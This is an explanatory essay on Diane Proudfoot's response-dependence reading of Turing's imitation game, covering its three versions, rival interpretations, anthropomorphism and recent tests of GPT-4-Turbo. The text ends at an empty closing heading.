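# Diane Proudfoot on Turing's imitation game, anthropomorphism and machine intelligence

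## Turing's three versions of the game and the two standard readings

Diane Proudfoot is a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. She writes about Alan Turing, the British mathematician, wartime codebreaker and computing pioneer, and especially about his test for machine thinking, which he called the imitation game and most people now call the Turing test. In its best-known form, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden computer and a hidden human, and must say which is which. Turing proposed that a computer can think if it misleads interrogators often enough. Philosophers have argued ever since about why anyone should accept that, and Proudfoot rejects both of the usual answers.

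According to her own short biography, the University of Queensland's *Professor Diane Proudfoot*, she is a Professor of Philosophy and founded the online Turing Archive for the History of Computing in 2000 with Jack Copeland, a colleague at Canterbury. The two have written a good deal together, and the university's publication list includes their 2012 handbook chapter on artificial intelligence and their 2019 study of how newspapers covered the first computers. But Proudfoot alone wrote the papers that set out her reading of Turing's test, including "Rethinking Turing's test" in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2013. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, an early and brief statement of her view, she thanks Copeland for pointing out that Turing's remarks on the nature of intelligence appear right beside his first description of the game. She also takes from Copeland and the philosopher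 James Moor the point that Turing was not trying to define thinking, but the claim that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond is her own.

### The three versions

Nearly everyone who discusses the test works from Turing's 1950 paper. Turing also described the game in 1948 and 1952, and Proudfoot bases much of her argument on those two texts.

The 1948 version appears at the end of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report Turing wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Computers were already a public controversy. Lord Mountbatten had announced in a 1946 speech that it now seemed possible to develop an "electronic brain", and newspapers around the world took up the story. The computing pioneer Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object that the phrase implied abilities the machines lacked. Very few people had access to a programmable computer, so Turing replaced it with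 what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper. He thought it was not hard to write rules for playing passable chess.

Turing's experiment needs three people, A, B and C. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates the paper machine, and should ideally be both a mathematician and a chess player in order to work it fairly fast. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine, with moves passed between two rooms. Turing remarked that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and added that he had done a less tidy version of this experiment.

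Turing headed this part of the report "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and the lines just before the experiment matter most to Proudfoot. Turing wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or can see little plan behind it, we feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people might therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had found out its rules. Elsewhere in the report, he remarked that anyone who plays chess with a paper machine has a distinct sense of facing "something alive".

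The famous version appeared two years later in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a game that involves no computer. A man (A) and a woman (B) answer questions from an interrogator (C), who sits in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers so that their voices give nothing away. The man tries to make C decide wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help C, probably by telling the truth. She can say that she is the woman, but so can the man. Turing then asks whether C will decide wrongly as often when a machine takes the man's part.

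In this version, conversation on almost any subject replaces chess. Turing's sample exchanges include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines, claiming no gift for poetry, and a chess problem. The player is also asked to add 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland lists this trick, a long pause and a plausible mistake, among the things the computer may do to force a wrong identification. The human contestant, by contrast, must help the interrogator.

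Some commentators conclude from the opening game that the computer must pass for a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, since later in the paper Turing gives the other part to a man, and in 1952 he spoke of a machine pretending to be a man. Proudfoot agrees, although her account of why Turing chose the game would hold on either reading. Both treat the man-imitates-woman game as the benchmark for scoring the machine.

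Turing gave the third version on BBC radio, in a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it twice that month; the text survives as Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). In this version, a jury replaces the single interrogator. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, each juror questions one hidden player, either the machine or the human, whereas the 1950 interrogator questions both. Each jury must judge "quite a number of times", sometimes really facing a man, and for the machine to pass, a "considerable proportion" of the jury "must be taken in by the pretence". Turing saw a danger that, under this arrangement, jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without thinking.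 He allowed jurors to say anything they liked. Proudfoot's article on the broadcast, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), includes his remark that the jury's questions don't have to be real questions, any more than those in a law court are.

### Why the game should replace the question

Turing opens the 1950 paper by asking "Can machines think?" but replaces the question within a page. He says that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, a Gallup poll could settle it, which he considers absurd. He asks instead whether one can imagine digital computers that "would do well in the imitation game". The main advantage he gives for the new question is that it separates intellectual capacities from physical ones, so a machine is not penalised for its appearance. But such advantages alone do not show that a machine must be thinking if it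 does well in the game, and Turing expected opinions to differ on whether the substitution was appropriate.

Turing meant success in the game to be enough for thinking, but he accepted that a thinking machine could fail. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection very strong and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Copeland infers from this that Turing cannot have been defining thinking, and Turing himself said on the radio, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

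The most common explanation of how the game is linked to thinking is behaviourist. It holds that thinking is nothing more than behaving as a thinker would. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, traces this reading to Wolfe Mays, a colleague of Turing's at Manchester, who called Turing's criterion "behaviourist" in 1952. The philosopher Ned Block gave the reading its most precise form in 1981. He finds in the test a conception of intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly, in words, to anything said. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges speaks of an operational definition, which defines a term by a procedure for checking whether it applies.

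This reading has much in its favour. Behaviourism was popular in the 1940s and 1950s, and scientists routinely operationalise what they study. Separately, in *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, Hodges points out that we judge other people's intelligence entirely from the outside, and that it would be unreasonable to hold a computer to a different standard once nobody can tell it from a person by questioning. A man who wins the opening game has not become a woman, but with intelligence, Hodges says, "imitation is as good as the real thing", and Turing restricts the players to typed words to isolate the one human characteristic of which this is true.

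Moor reads the game inductively. He argued in 1976 that we believe other people think because their thinking is part of a theory we use to explain what they do, one that postulates inner information processes, and that we could come to know about a computer's thinking in the same way. On this view, the game is a way to gather evidence. If a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have "good inductive grounds" for saying that it thinks, but we could still change our minds if it played badly the next day. That flexibility is attractive, and it suits Turing's refusal to give a definition. The inductive reading can also accommodate Block's imaginary machine, which plays perfectly by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. We would have had good evidence and drawn a false conclusion from it, as sometimes happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* leans toward this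 reading, attributing to Turing only the claim that a machine able to converse with us gives us good grounds to suppose it has our kind of intelligence.

The two camps have not always been clearly separate. Mays called Turing a behaviourist in 1952 but co-wrote a 1957 paper that describes Turing as trying to define thought processes in terms of formal machine states.

### Proudfoot's objections

Proudfoot argues that the game tests the interrogator, because the score records how often the interrogator goes wrong. A behaviourist would need a reason to test the interrogator. The natural one is that the interrogator serves as an instrument, and that fooling the interrogator shows the machine's behaviour to be suitably human. Proudfoot objects that this is a needlessly roundabout way to test a machine, and that the inference is invalid anyway, because the interrogator may be gullible or the programmer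 lucky.

Gullibility and luck are reasons to run many games with many interrogators, as Turing intended when he wrote of using a number of them and compiling statistics. It is also hard to think of a better instrument than a person for judging open-ended conversation. The objection shows that the behaviourist has chosen an indirect method, but it doesn't show that Turing wasn't a behaviourist.

Neither standard reading easily explains the design of the game. If only behaviour counts, Turing could have hidden the machine and set it a series of cognitive tasks, with no deception and no human contestant. Proudfoot thinks the design is just as puzzling on the inductive reading. A defender of either reading can reply that the human contestant provides a standard of comparison, but the deception is harder to explain. Hodges partly concedes this in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, which calls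 the need for deceit "rather odd" and the man-imitates-woman game irrelevant. Dismissing Turing's own opening example weakens an interpretation, particularly if Copeland is right that the example shows how to score the test.

Proudfoot relies mainly on what Turing wrote and said outside the 1950 paper. If, as Turing says, our state of mind matters as much as the properties of the object, then behaviour cannot be sufficient for intelligence, since behaviour is one of those properties. The point about definitions leaves a behaviourist free to give up the word "definition" and still claim that the right behaviour is enough, but this argument rules out that claim. Turing's remark also counts against Moor, since a machine's inner processes are properties of the object too.

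Proudfoot also cites the 1952 broadcast against Moor. Newman said that, as he understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. But a ban on looking inside is consistent with Moor's reading, since anyone who infers hidden processes from outward performance does so without seeing them. Another of Turing's remarks from the broadcast is stronger evidence against Moor. Turing said that once one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one no longer regards it as thinking but as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". This would be a strange thing to say if he held that thinking consists in those workings.

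However, Proudfoot's two best quotations from Turing are both about what people *regard* as intelligent (1948) or as thinking (1952). A behaviourist, or Moor, could accept both as descriptions of how people come to their judgements and still deny that they explain what intelligence is. Proudfoot needs them to be about intelligence itself, but Turing's wording alone does not require this reading.

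### Whether Turing meant it as a test

Some readers would say that these interpretations attribute to Turing a philosophy he never offered. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that Turing meant his test as "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", a challenge hard enough to satisfy the strictest sceptic. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, denies that Turing proposed a test of intelligence. In Sloman's view, Turing made a technological prediction and used it as a framework for refuting common arguments against intelligent machines, and he was "far too intelligent to propose a test with so many flaws". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the test a joke. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, described the 1950 paper as intended more as "propaganda" than as a deep contribution to philosophy, and remembered Turing reading parts of it aloud with a smile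 and sometimes a giggle.

Proudfoot replies that Dennett still treats the game as a test for thinking, and that Turing must therefore have had some idea, however undeveloped, of why passing it would count. She accepts Sloman's compliment but argues that the flaws belong to the behaviourist reading, which is a reason to give up that reading and keep the test. Turing repeatedly called the game a test and also called it a criterion for thinking, and she proposes to start by taking him at his word.

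Taking Turing at his word seems the right place to start. He could enjoy writing a polemic and still mean what he said in it. Gandy's anecdote also concerns only the 1950 paper, whereas Turing described the chess experiment in a report to a government laboratory and said he had tried it. But his statements are a little less firm than Proudfoot makes them. On the radio he suggested calling machines that pass "Grade A" machines, so as not to beg the question of whether they think. He said that asking whether machines could pass was not the same as asking whether they think, but was near enough for the discussion.

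## Proudfoot's reading: intelligence depends partly on the observer

Proudfoot thinks that when Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", he had hold of an idea that philosophers worked out decades later under the name of response-dependence. Their usual example is colour. We could say that a tomato is red because of the light its surface reflects, and leave people out of it. A response-dependence theorist thinks that this omits part of what "red" means, and offers something like this instead:

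*Something is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions.*

The reflected light explains why tomatoes look red to us, but on this view redness is more than the light. Beauty and moral goodness may also depend on observers in this way. A colour-blind person, or someone looking at the tomato under a yellow street lamp, can still be wrong about its colour, so colour is not a matter of opinion. It is hard, though, to say which observers and conditions are normal. Wheeler (2020) notes in *Deceptive Appearances* that the formula becomes true but trivial if "normal observers" just means people who get colours right.

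Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, argues by elimination that Turing took the observer's response to be part of the concept of intelligence. Turing wrote in 1948 that when we judge whether something is intelligent, our own state of mind matters as much as the object. He might have meant only that every judgement needs a judge, but he wrote as if intelligence were a special case. Or he might have meant that our state of mind leads us astray, but then it is odd that he went straight on to describe an experiment in which the machine does well precisely when the observer imagines intelligence in it.

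### Deriving Turing's criterion

If we put intelligence in place of colour, we get the general formula:

*Something is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to normal observers in normal conditions.*

Proudfoot then adjusts this to fit what Turing said about computers. She drops the "only if", because Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail his test. For the normal observer she takes Turing's "average" interrogator, who must not be an expert on machines. This fits the 1948 passage about finding out a machine's rules. For the normal conditions she takes the unrestricted game, in which the interrogator can raise almost any subject. The chess version of 1948 would be much easier for a machine. Finally, she limits the formula to the actual world. The result is what she calls Turing's criterion:

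*A computer thinks if, in the actual world and in an unrestricted game, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator.*

In a footnote to her 2013 paper, which Wheeler quotes, Proudfoot fixes the meaning of "appears intelligent" by tying it to the benchmark set by the man-imitates-woman game. This treats seeming intelligent and seeming human as the same thing. An interrogator might find one of the players brilliant and identify it as the machine for that reason. This isn't a problem, because a machine's failure in the game proves nothing. It is more of a problem that a machine might pass for a person who isn't saying anything very intelligent. Proudfoot relies on the unrestricted questioning to stop simple conversational programs from passing.

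### The lookup-table machine

The last clause is there because of Block's imaginary lookup-table machine. The machine would fool anyone, but it seems wrong to say it thinks. Block concedes that the machine is only logically possible. The table would have too many entries to exist, and no device could search it in anything like real time.

Max Newman had made a similar point in the 1952 broadcast. He said that one could write a routine in an hour or so to make the Manchester computer analyse every possible game of chess, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to finish. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. Proudfoot infers that Turing cared about machines that could really exist, and she makes this part of the criterion.

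Tying the formula to the actual world may only be a way of getting rid of a counterexample. Proudfoot has a precedent, because some theorists of colour do the same. But they usually do it to hold the *observers* fixed, so that tomatoes would still have been red if human eyes had evolved differently, whereas Proudfoot's clause restricts the machines. If we hold only the interrogators fixed, Block's machine would strike people like us as intelligent.

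Proudfoot can fairly say that a criterion for real computers implies nothing about imaginary ones, so Block's machine does not refute her criterion. But this doesn't explain why the imaginary machine isn't thinking. The natural explanation is that the machine works in the wrong way. Proudfoot can't easily give that explanation, because she denies that thinking consists in any inner process. She could instead accept that the machine would be thinking if it existed, but then she wouldn't need the clause.

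In a footnote, Proudfoot considers what would follow if someone built such a table. She cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who argues that it could be computationally equivalent to a very clever program. If so, she says, the machine's success would not be a false positive on either of the standard readings. This point concerns her rivals' views and does not affect her own. The clause is well supported by what Turing said, but as philosophy it excludes the counterexample without answering it.

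### Free will and the child machine

Proudfoot also supports her reading with Turing's treatment of free will. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In the 1940s, Hartree and Jefferson said much the same about electronic computers. Many thinkers of the time took free will to mean being the true origin of one's actions.

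Turing considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him frequently. He admitted that this was largely because he calculated carelessly, and he expected critics to credit the surprise to him and not to the machine. So he returned to the question when he discussed machines that learn. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and having it educated by a competent schoolmaster who would know little about its inner workings. If a machine did something interesting that we had not anticipated, Turing was "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". He compared our surprise to a teacher's pleasure when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught.

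From this Proudfoot derives a second criterion:

*A computer has free will if, in the actual world, it appears to be the ultimate origin of its actions to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience.*

"Average" here means only that the educators don't know the machine's design. The view is a form of compatibilism, which holds that an action can be free even if earlier causes fully determine it. Hodges and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead connect Turing's mature view with physics. As a young man, Turing had written a short essay, "Nature of Spirit", in which the will acts on atoms in the brain. In a 2017 chapter on free will, Proudfoot replies that he had moved on from that idea. In 1950 he remarked that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, but that he would not use the phrase. A year later he said that genuine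 randomness wasn't necessary, since a machine that uses the digits of π, for example, can *appear* random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

Copeland reads these passages more cautiously, taking Turing to mean that a deterministic machine could convincingly imitate a free agent. Proudfoot replies that Turing was inclined to say the machine had originated something, not merely that it seemed to. She is right about that sentence. But Turing also said that a machine imitating a brain "must appear to behave as if it had free will", and he left open the possibility that our own feeling of freedom is an illusion. The teacher's surprise could also be evidence that the machine has originated something, rather than part of what originating is. So the parallel with free will fits Proudfoot's reading well, but it would not persuade someone who already doubted that reading.

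### Why computation is not enough

Philosophers often credit Turing with the computational theory of mind, which holds that mental processes are computations. They include Jerry Fodor, who championed the theory, and John Searle, who attacked it. Proudfoot thinks both were wrong about Turing.

Proudfoot's target is a deliberately weak version of the theory, David Chalmers's "minimal computationalism", which holds that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. It takes no position on whether the computation is digital or analogue, or whether it must involve meaning. Proudfoot argues that if an observer's response is part of what it is to be intelligent, then no inner structure is enough. A perfect computational copy of a mind would not be a mind *just because* it was a copy. She sees no conflict between this and Turing's description of the brain as a digital computing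 machine, since, in her phrase, "the brain is computational, but not the mind".

This argument needs more than Turing's criterion, which gives only a sufficient condition for thinking. Success in the game could be sufficient, but so could the right computational structure. To rule out the second, Proudfoot needs the stronger claim that intelligence *always* depends partly on an observer's response. She bases that claim on the same two remarks, from 1948 and 1952, which may only describe what people regard as intelligent.

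It is also unclear how much her conclusion would change in practice. If a machine's program determines what it types, and what it types determines how average interrogators react, then the right program guarantees a pass as long as people react as they do now. Proudfoot can accept this, since she and the computationalist may agree about which machines think and disagree only about what makes them thinkers.

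### What Turing meant by "emotional"

The philosopher Peter Millican doubts the first step of Proudfoot's argument. In a 2021 chapter, which Proudfoot quotes at length, he takes "emotional" in roughly its everyday sense. He reads Turing as pointing out that our judgements of intelligence depend on our own assumptions, and that we should guard against this. On this reading, the passage is about the "overcoming of prejudice" and does not make intelligence response-dependent.

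Proudfoot replies that Turing used the word "emotional" in three ways, which *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014) sets out most fully. An emotional *concept* is a response-dependent one. An emotional *argument* is an irrational one, such as the religious objection to thinking machines or the refusal to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals. Turing thought such arguments hardly worth refuting. Emotional *communication* is a half-joking name for the "pleasure" and "pain" signals he proposed using to train one of his child machines. A pleasure signal confirms a tentative entry in the machine's table of instructions, and a pain signal cancels it. Turing stressed that this does not assume that the machine has feelings. So we cannot infer from the word alone that Turing considered judgements of intelligence biased.

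That is fair, but the word alone doesn't show the opposite either. In the 1948 report, Turing dismisses some objections as "purely emotional" but adds that they "cannot be wholly ignored, because the idea of 'intelligence' is itself emotional". The "because" connects the first two senses, which makes them hard to separate cleanly. Proudfoot's reading can explain the connection, since if attitudes help to settle what is intelligent, hostile attitudes will matter. But then she has to explain why the hostile ones shouldn't count, and the rule about average interrogators excludes experts, not people who dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Hiding the machine helps, though Millican could equally say that Turing hid it to overcome prejudice.

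Proudfoot better explains what Millican leaves unexplained. Millican says that Turing never explains why he replaces one question with the other, calls the opening of the 1950 paper "cavalier and rather confusing", and suggests that Turing may sometimes have been careless. But Millican doesn't suggest that Turing was careless in the 1948 report. An interpretation that discounts the author's words should explain a lot in return, and Millican's explains less than Proudfoot's.

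### Whether the concept is any use to science

Bernardo Gonçalves, like Millican, thinks that Turing was guarding against bias, in this case the conviction that machines can never think. In his doctoral thesis, *Machines will think*, Gonçalves (2020) also argues that an emotional concept is a "mathematically-empty notion", and that nobody could come close to building an intelligent machine with one. If appearances were all that mattered, Turing would have done better to build a machine just to deceive, and "mechanical parrots" with stock replies would do well in the game.

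Proudfoot answers that a test doesn't have to explain how to build an intelligent machine. Anyone trying to build one needs to know when they have succeeded, and the game could also guide the work if the human player were first a child and later an adult. She also sees no reason to expect stock replies to survive unrestricted questioning. Gonçalves also objects that a judgement is objective only if it depends solely on properties that an instrument could measure. Proudfoot points out that many philosophers of science require only that an objective judgement be free of personal bias, and she thinks judgements under Turing's criterion could meet that standard.

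These are good answers to the charge of uselessness. But Gonçalves chiefly objects to treating the emotional concept as the *whole* of Turing's concept, and identifies learning as the other half. From 1947 onwards, Turing repeatedly said that an intelligent machine should learn from experience by altering its own instructions. Around 1951 he warned against choosing a machine's experiences so that they automatically gave it a structure planned in advance. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost like putting a man inside the machine. Yet a machine trained this way might appear just as intelligent as one that wasn't. Turing seems to have cared how a machine acquired its abilities, and Proudfoot's replies to Gonçalves don't address this.

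### Whether society decides

Shlomo Danziger's view is closer to Proudfoot's, but gives society the role that she gives the interrogator. Danziger reads Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent if human society sees it as intelligent. Success in the game would help bring about this change in attitude, but would not by itself make the machine intelligent. Floyd (2022), in *Revisiting the Turing Test*, also gives the game a social purpose, as an experiment in how people's ways of talking to one another change in the presence of machines. Turing did predict that by the end of the century the use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

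Proudfoot replies that Turing had little respect for majority opinion, as his dismissal of a Gallup poll shows. In a talk from about 1951, he said his aim was to question the commonplace that you cannot make a machine think for you. He also called the game a criterion for thinking, without mentioning social acceptance. She adds that Turing expected people to explain away each success by a machine, as Douglas Hofstadter later did when he concluded from the computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov that chess doesn't require thought. So Turing could hardly have hoped that the game would win people over.

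This last argument is weak, since Danziger can treat the reaction as the prejudice that Turing expected to fade. The other arguments don't have that problem, and they are enough to make Danziger's reading the less likely one. Turing could predict how people would speak without offering a theory of what would make them right.

### Whether responses only point to something deeper

Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, accepts that Turing held a response-dependence view but thinks Proudfoot has picked the wrong kind. On the usual account of red, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right conditions. By contrast, people first picked out water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but these responses only fixed what the word refers to, which turned out to be H2O, so a liquid that seemed just like water but had a different chemistry would not be water.

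Wheeler thinks that intelligence, for Turing, is like water. When a machine does well in the game, we provisionally count it as intelligent, assuming that it has whatever computational organisation underlies intelligence. If we later find that it doesn't, we can change our minds. Proudfoot had declined to choose between the two models, saying the question was anachronistic and that Turing's remarks suggest both. Wheeler replies that she has already chosen, because she denies that a machine's inner computation could be evidence of its intelligence, and that denial makes sense only if intelligence is like red.

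The water model has the advantage of giving the object's own properties the weight that Turing gave them. It also provides a principled reason to deny that Block's machine is intelligent, because a lookup table is the wrong kind of internal mechanism. Finally, it avoids a possible circularity. A sensation of red need not itself be red, but it takes intelligence to judge that something is intelligent, so Proudfoot's account seems to explain intelligence in terms of itself. Wheeler presents this circularity as a threat to her account, not a refutation of it.

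Wheeler also asks how an expert who refuses to call a machine intelligent can be mistaken. On Proudfoot's account, the expert seems to be wrong merely for disagreeing with people who know less. But the objection assumes that Turing thought the expert was mistaken, and in 1948 he described such a disagreement without saying that either side was wrong.

Turing's remark about donkey-work is a further problem for Wheeler. If intelligence were a hidden computational organisation, discovering that organisation should confirm that the machine thinks, just as finding H2O confirms that we have water. But Turing says that once we see the causes at work, we stop regarding the process as thinking. Wheeler's version also makes a pass in the test provisional, which brings it close to Moor's inductive reading and makes it harder to explain why Turing spoke of a criterion.

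Proudfoot could make these points, but she has not published a full reply. In 2022 she said she would answer Wheeler in a paper called "Intelligence Naturalized, Turing-Style", which would also discuss whether intelligence is real if it depends on observers. No paper with that title seems to have appeared. Until she replies, the circularity objection stands, and the question of what the machine itself contributes remains open. Turing gave the properties of the object as much weight as our state of mind, but his criterion, as Proudfoot states it, doesn't mention those properties.

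## Anthropomorphism and whether any machine has passed

People readily treat things as though they had minds, which poses a difficulty for anyone who thinks intelligence depends partly on how people respond. Proudfoot (2011), in *Anthropomorphism and AI*, asks how we can trust any demonstration of machine intelligence when even AI researchers slip into make-believe about their machines. She calls this the forensic problem of anthropomorphism and argues that Turing's game solves it.

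### Researchers and their robots

The later article *Anthropomorphism* (Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of how researchers have described machines. One called a robot vacuum cleaner named Sozzy "friendly", and three others said that Frantic, their creature made of Lego bricks, "does nothing but think". Publications about Kismet, a robot with a movable face that Cynthia Breazeal built, describe it as having a "contented smile", a "sorrowful expression" and a "big grin".

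Drew McDermott had warned against this in 1976, advising colleagues to describe their programs in colourless technical terms. Some roboticists follow this advice in part, saying only that their robots have emotional behaviour, not that they have emotions. Zlotowski and colleagues think even this goes too far, because saying that a machine smiles implies that it means to communicate something and is probably happy.

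Some of this talk may be harmless. The same article points out that we say Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street without believing that he exists. Someone who ticks "happy" on a questionnaire about a robot's face may only mean that a person with that face would be happy. Turing joked that his child machine could not go to school without the other children making "excessive fun of it". But the forensic problem arises whenever researchers drift between pretending and believing, because we then can't tell which of the two led to a favourable verdict.

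*More Human Than Human* (Złotowski, Proudfoot and Bartneck, 2013) describes the suggestion that adults humanise newborns too, for instance by taking a reflex for a smile. The adult smiles back, and the baby learns to be sociable partly because people already treat it as sociable. Kismet's designers hoped that a robot could learn in the same way. This makes the problem of anthropomorphism harder, because if humanising helps to produce a mind in a baby, it is unclear why it couldn't do so in a robot. Some AI researchers conclude that having a mind is just being seen to have one. Proudfoot and her co-authors resist this, because a car is not a person however its owner feels about it. But Proudfoot's own account of intelligence comes close to that conclusion, so she needs a way to decide which responses to a machine count towards its being intelligent.

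### The dispute over "mindless intelligence"

One way to avoid the problem is to stop trying to build machines that resemble us. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack complained that AI researchers behave "as if human intelligence is next to godliness", and urged them to study "mindless" intelligence, which doesn't depend on anything like a human mind. Other critics said that aiming for human-like AI held researchers to an unrealistic standard. If they are right, the forensic problem matters much less, because engineers can check whether a program does its job without asking whether it has a mind.

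Zlotowski and colleagues reply that this complaint may really be about symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules, and that other routes to human-like AI might do better. Language models have since supported this reply, because they learned to converse from text rather than from hand-written rules. The researchers also question whether there is any "generic" intelligence to study. Perhaps human beings are the standard for what we mean by "intelligence", as a metal bar in Paris was once the standard for the metre.

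This second reply is only tentative (a "perhaps"), and Proudfoot doesn't need it. Turing's criterion is only a sufficient condition for thinking, so it allows for intelligence quite unlike ours. Pollack can pursue mindless intelligence while others use the game to test machines that are supposed to think as people do.

### How the game guards against humanising

Proudfoot finds two safeguards against anthropomorphism in the game. First, it discourages interrogators from humanising a contestant, because they risk the embarrassment of mistaking a computer for a person. As evidence, she notes that judges in the early Loebner Prize contests, a competition for conversational programs, were so suspicious that they sometimes classed humans as computers. Second, the game controls for any humanising that remains. An interrogator who tends to see a mind behind any typed sentence will do so in both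 of the parallel conversations, so over enough games the tendency should favour neither contestant.

The evidence for the deterrent is weaker than it looks. Those Loebner judges interviewed contestants one at a time, so they could play safe by answering "machine", like the jurors in Turing's 1952 version. In the three-player game exactly one contestant is a machine, so every wrong answer mistakes a computer for a person, and the interrogator has no safe answer. Fear of embarrassment may still make the interrogator more careful.

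So the test has to rely mainly on the parallel conversations to control for anthropomorphism, and they work well against a general tendency to humanise. An interrogator who found both contestants equally human would have to guess, and the machine would win about half the time. The control is weaker when a machine is designed to trigger this tendency more strongly than an ordinary person does. Zlotowski and colleagues assume that the interrogator's tendency is equally present in both interviews. That is plausible, but the two contestants may still trigger it to different degrees.

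Neither safeguard helps much with robots that look human. In an open game, where interrogators can see both a lifelike robot and a person, they might concentrate on skin and facial muscles, which have nothing to do with thinking. If the game hides both contestants, the robot's realistic face doesn't affect the result. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in "artificial flesh".

Many people think that our readiness to see minds everywhere ruins the test. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless*, the science writer Philip Ball reports that expert speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper were fairly unanimous that it does, and he argues that Turing "miscalibrated human behaviour". But Turing had noticed this readiness by 1948, as his remark about playing chess against a paper machine shows. The objection is a good one against a private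 chat with a chatbot. To apply it to the three-player game, Ball would also have to explain why projecting minds onto things should help the machine more than the human player.

### Whether a response can be mistaken

Proudfoot holds that seeming intelligent is part of being intelligent, but that people can still be wrong to think that Frantic thinks. She calls this *misplaced* anthropomorphism. On her account, responses count only if they come from normal observers in normal conditions, just as a theorist of colour would discount how a tomato looks under a yellow street lamp. In *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, she explains that these requirements are meant to keep individual biases from distorting the judgement. A roboticist admiring a robot across the laboratory doesn't meet them, because the roboticist is not an average interrogator and is not playing the game.

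This is a good reason not to trust the roboticist, but it doesn't show that the roboticist is wrong. To call the response mistaken, Proudfoot would need the "only if" she dropped from the formula. Distrust is probably enough for the forensic problem.

Her answer also limits how she can dispute a claim that a machine has passed. In an early article, Proudfoot wrote that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is intelligent. So if average interrogators take a machine for a person often enough, she can't object that they were only humanising it, and would have to show that the game was not properly run.

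### Three ways to score the game

Commentators disagree about how often is often enough. Suppose that a machine fools 35% of its interrogators.

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He was forecasting how fast the technology would improve, but some commentators treat the figure as the pass mark. By that standard, a machine has to fool at least 30% of interrogators, and ours passes. Two years later, however, Turing said that success in the test was at least a hundred years away, which would be odd if he had thought that fooling 30% was success.

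Others say the machine must do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. Chance is 50%, so our machine fails.

Proudfoot compares the machine with the man in the man-imitates-woman game, as Turing's own question suggests. By this rule, a machine that fools interrogators in 35% of games passes if men fool them in 30% and fails if men fool them in half. Judging the machine's result therefore requires running the all-human game too.

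This rule has the best support in Turing's text. But it makes the standard for machines depend on how well men can pass for women in typed conversation, which may vary from place to place and has probably changed since Turing wrote. A defender could say that any human benchmark will vary in this way, but men's skill at passing for women is still an odd basis for deciding whether a machine thinks.

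### The test at Canterbury

In 2024 Proudfoot wrote in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that no reported test had yet followed the parameters Turing specified. She therefore considered claims of success for systems such as Google's LaMDA and ChatGPT moot. She and three colleagues then ran their own test.

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, in the three-player game. As a benchmark, they also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman. They ran 37 trials of each game, with no time limit. GPT-4-Turbo fooled the interrogators in only one trial (under 3%), while men fooled them in 57% of trials, so GPT-4-Turbo failed under all three scoring rules.

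Interrogators were right in 16 of the 37 benchmark trials, which is what we might expect from guessing, so Proudfoot's rule was about as strict as the chance rule in this experiment. With so few trials, though, the true success rate for men could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. That uncertainty hardly matters when a machine has fooled one interrogator, but it would matter a great deal if a machine fooled half of them.

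The result is weak evidence about language models in general, because the experiment tested only GPT-4-Turbo, which was no longer the newest model when the paper appeared in January 2025.

### The test at San Diego

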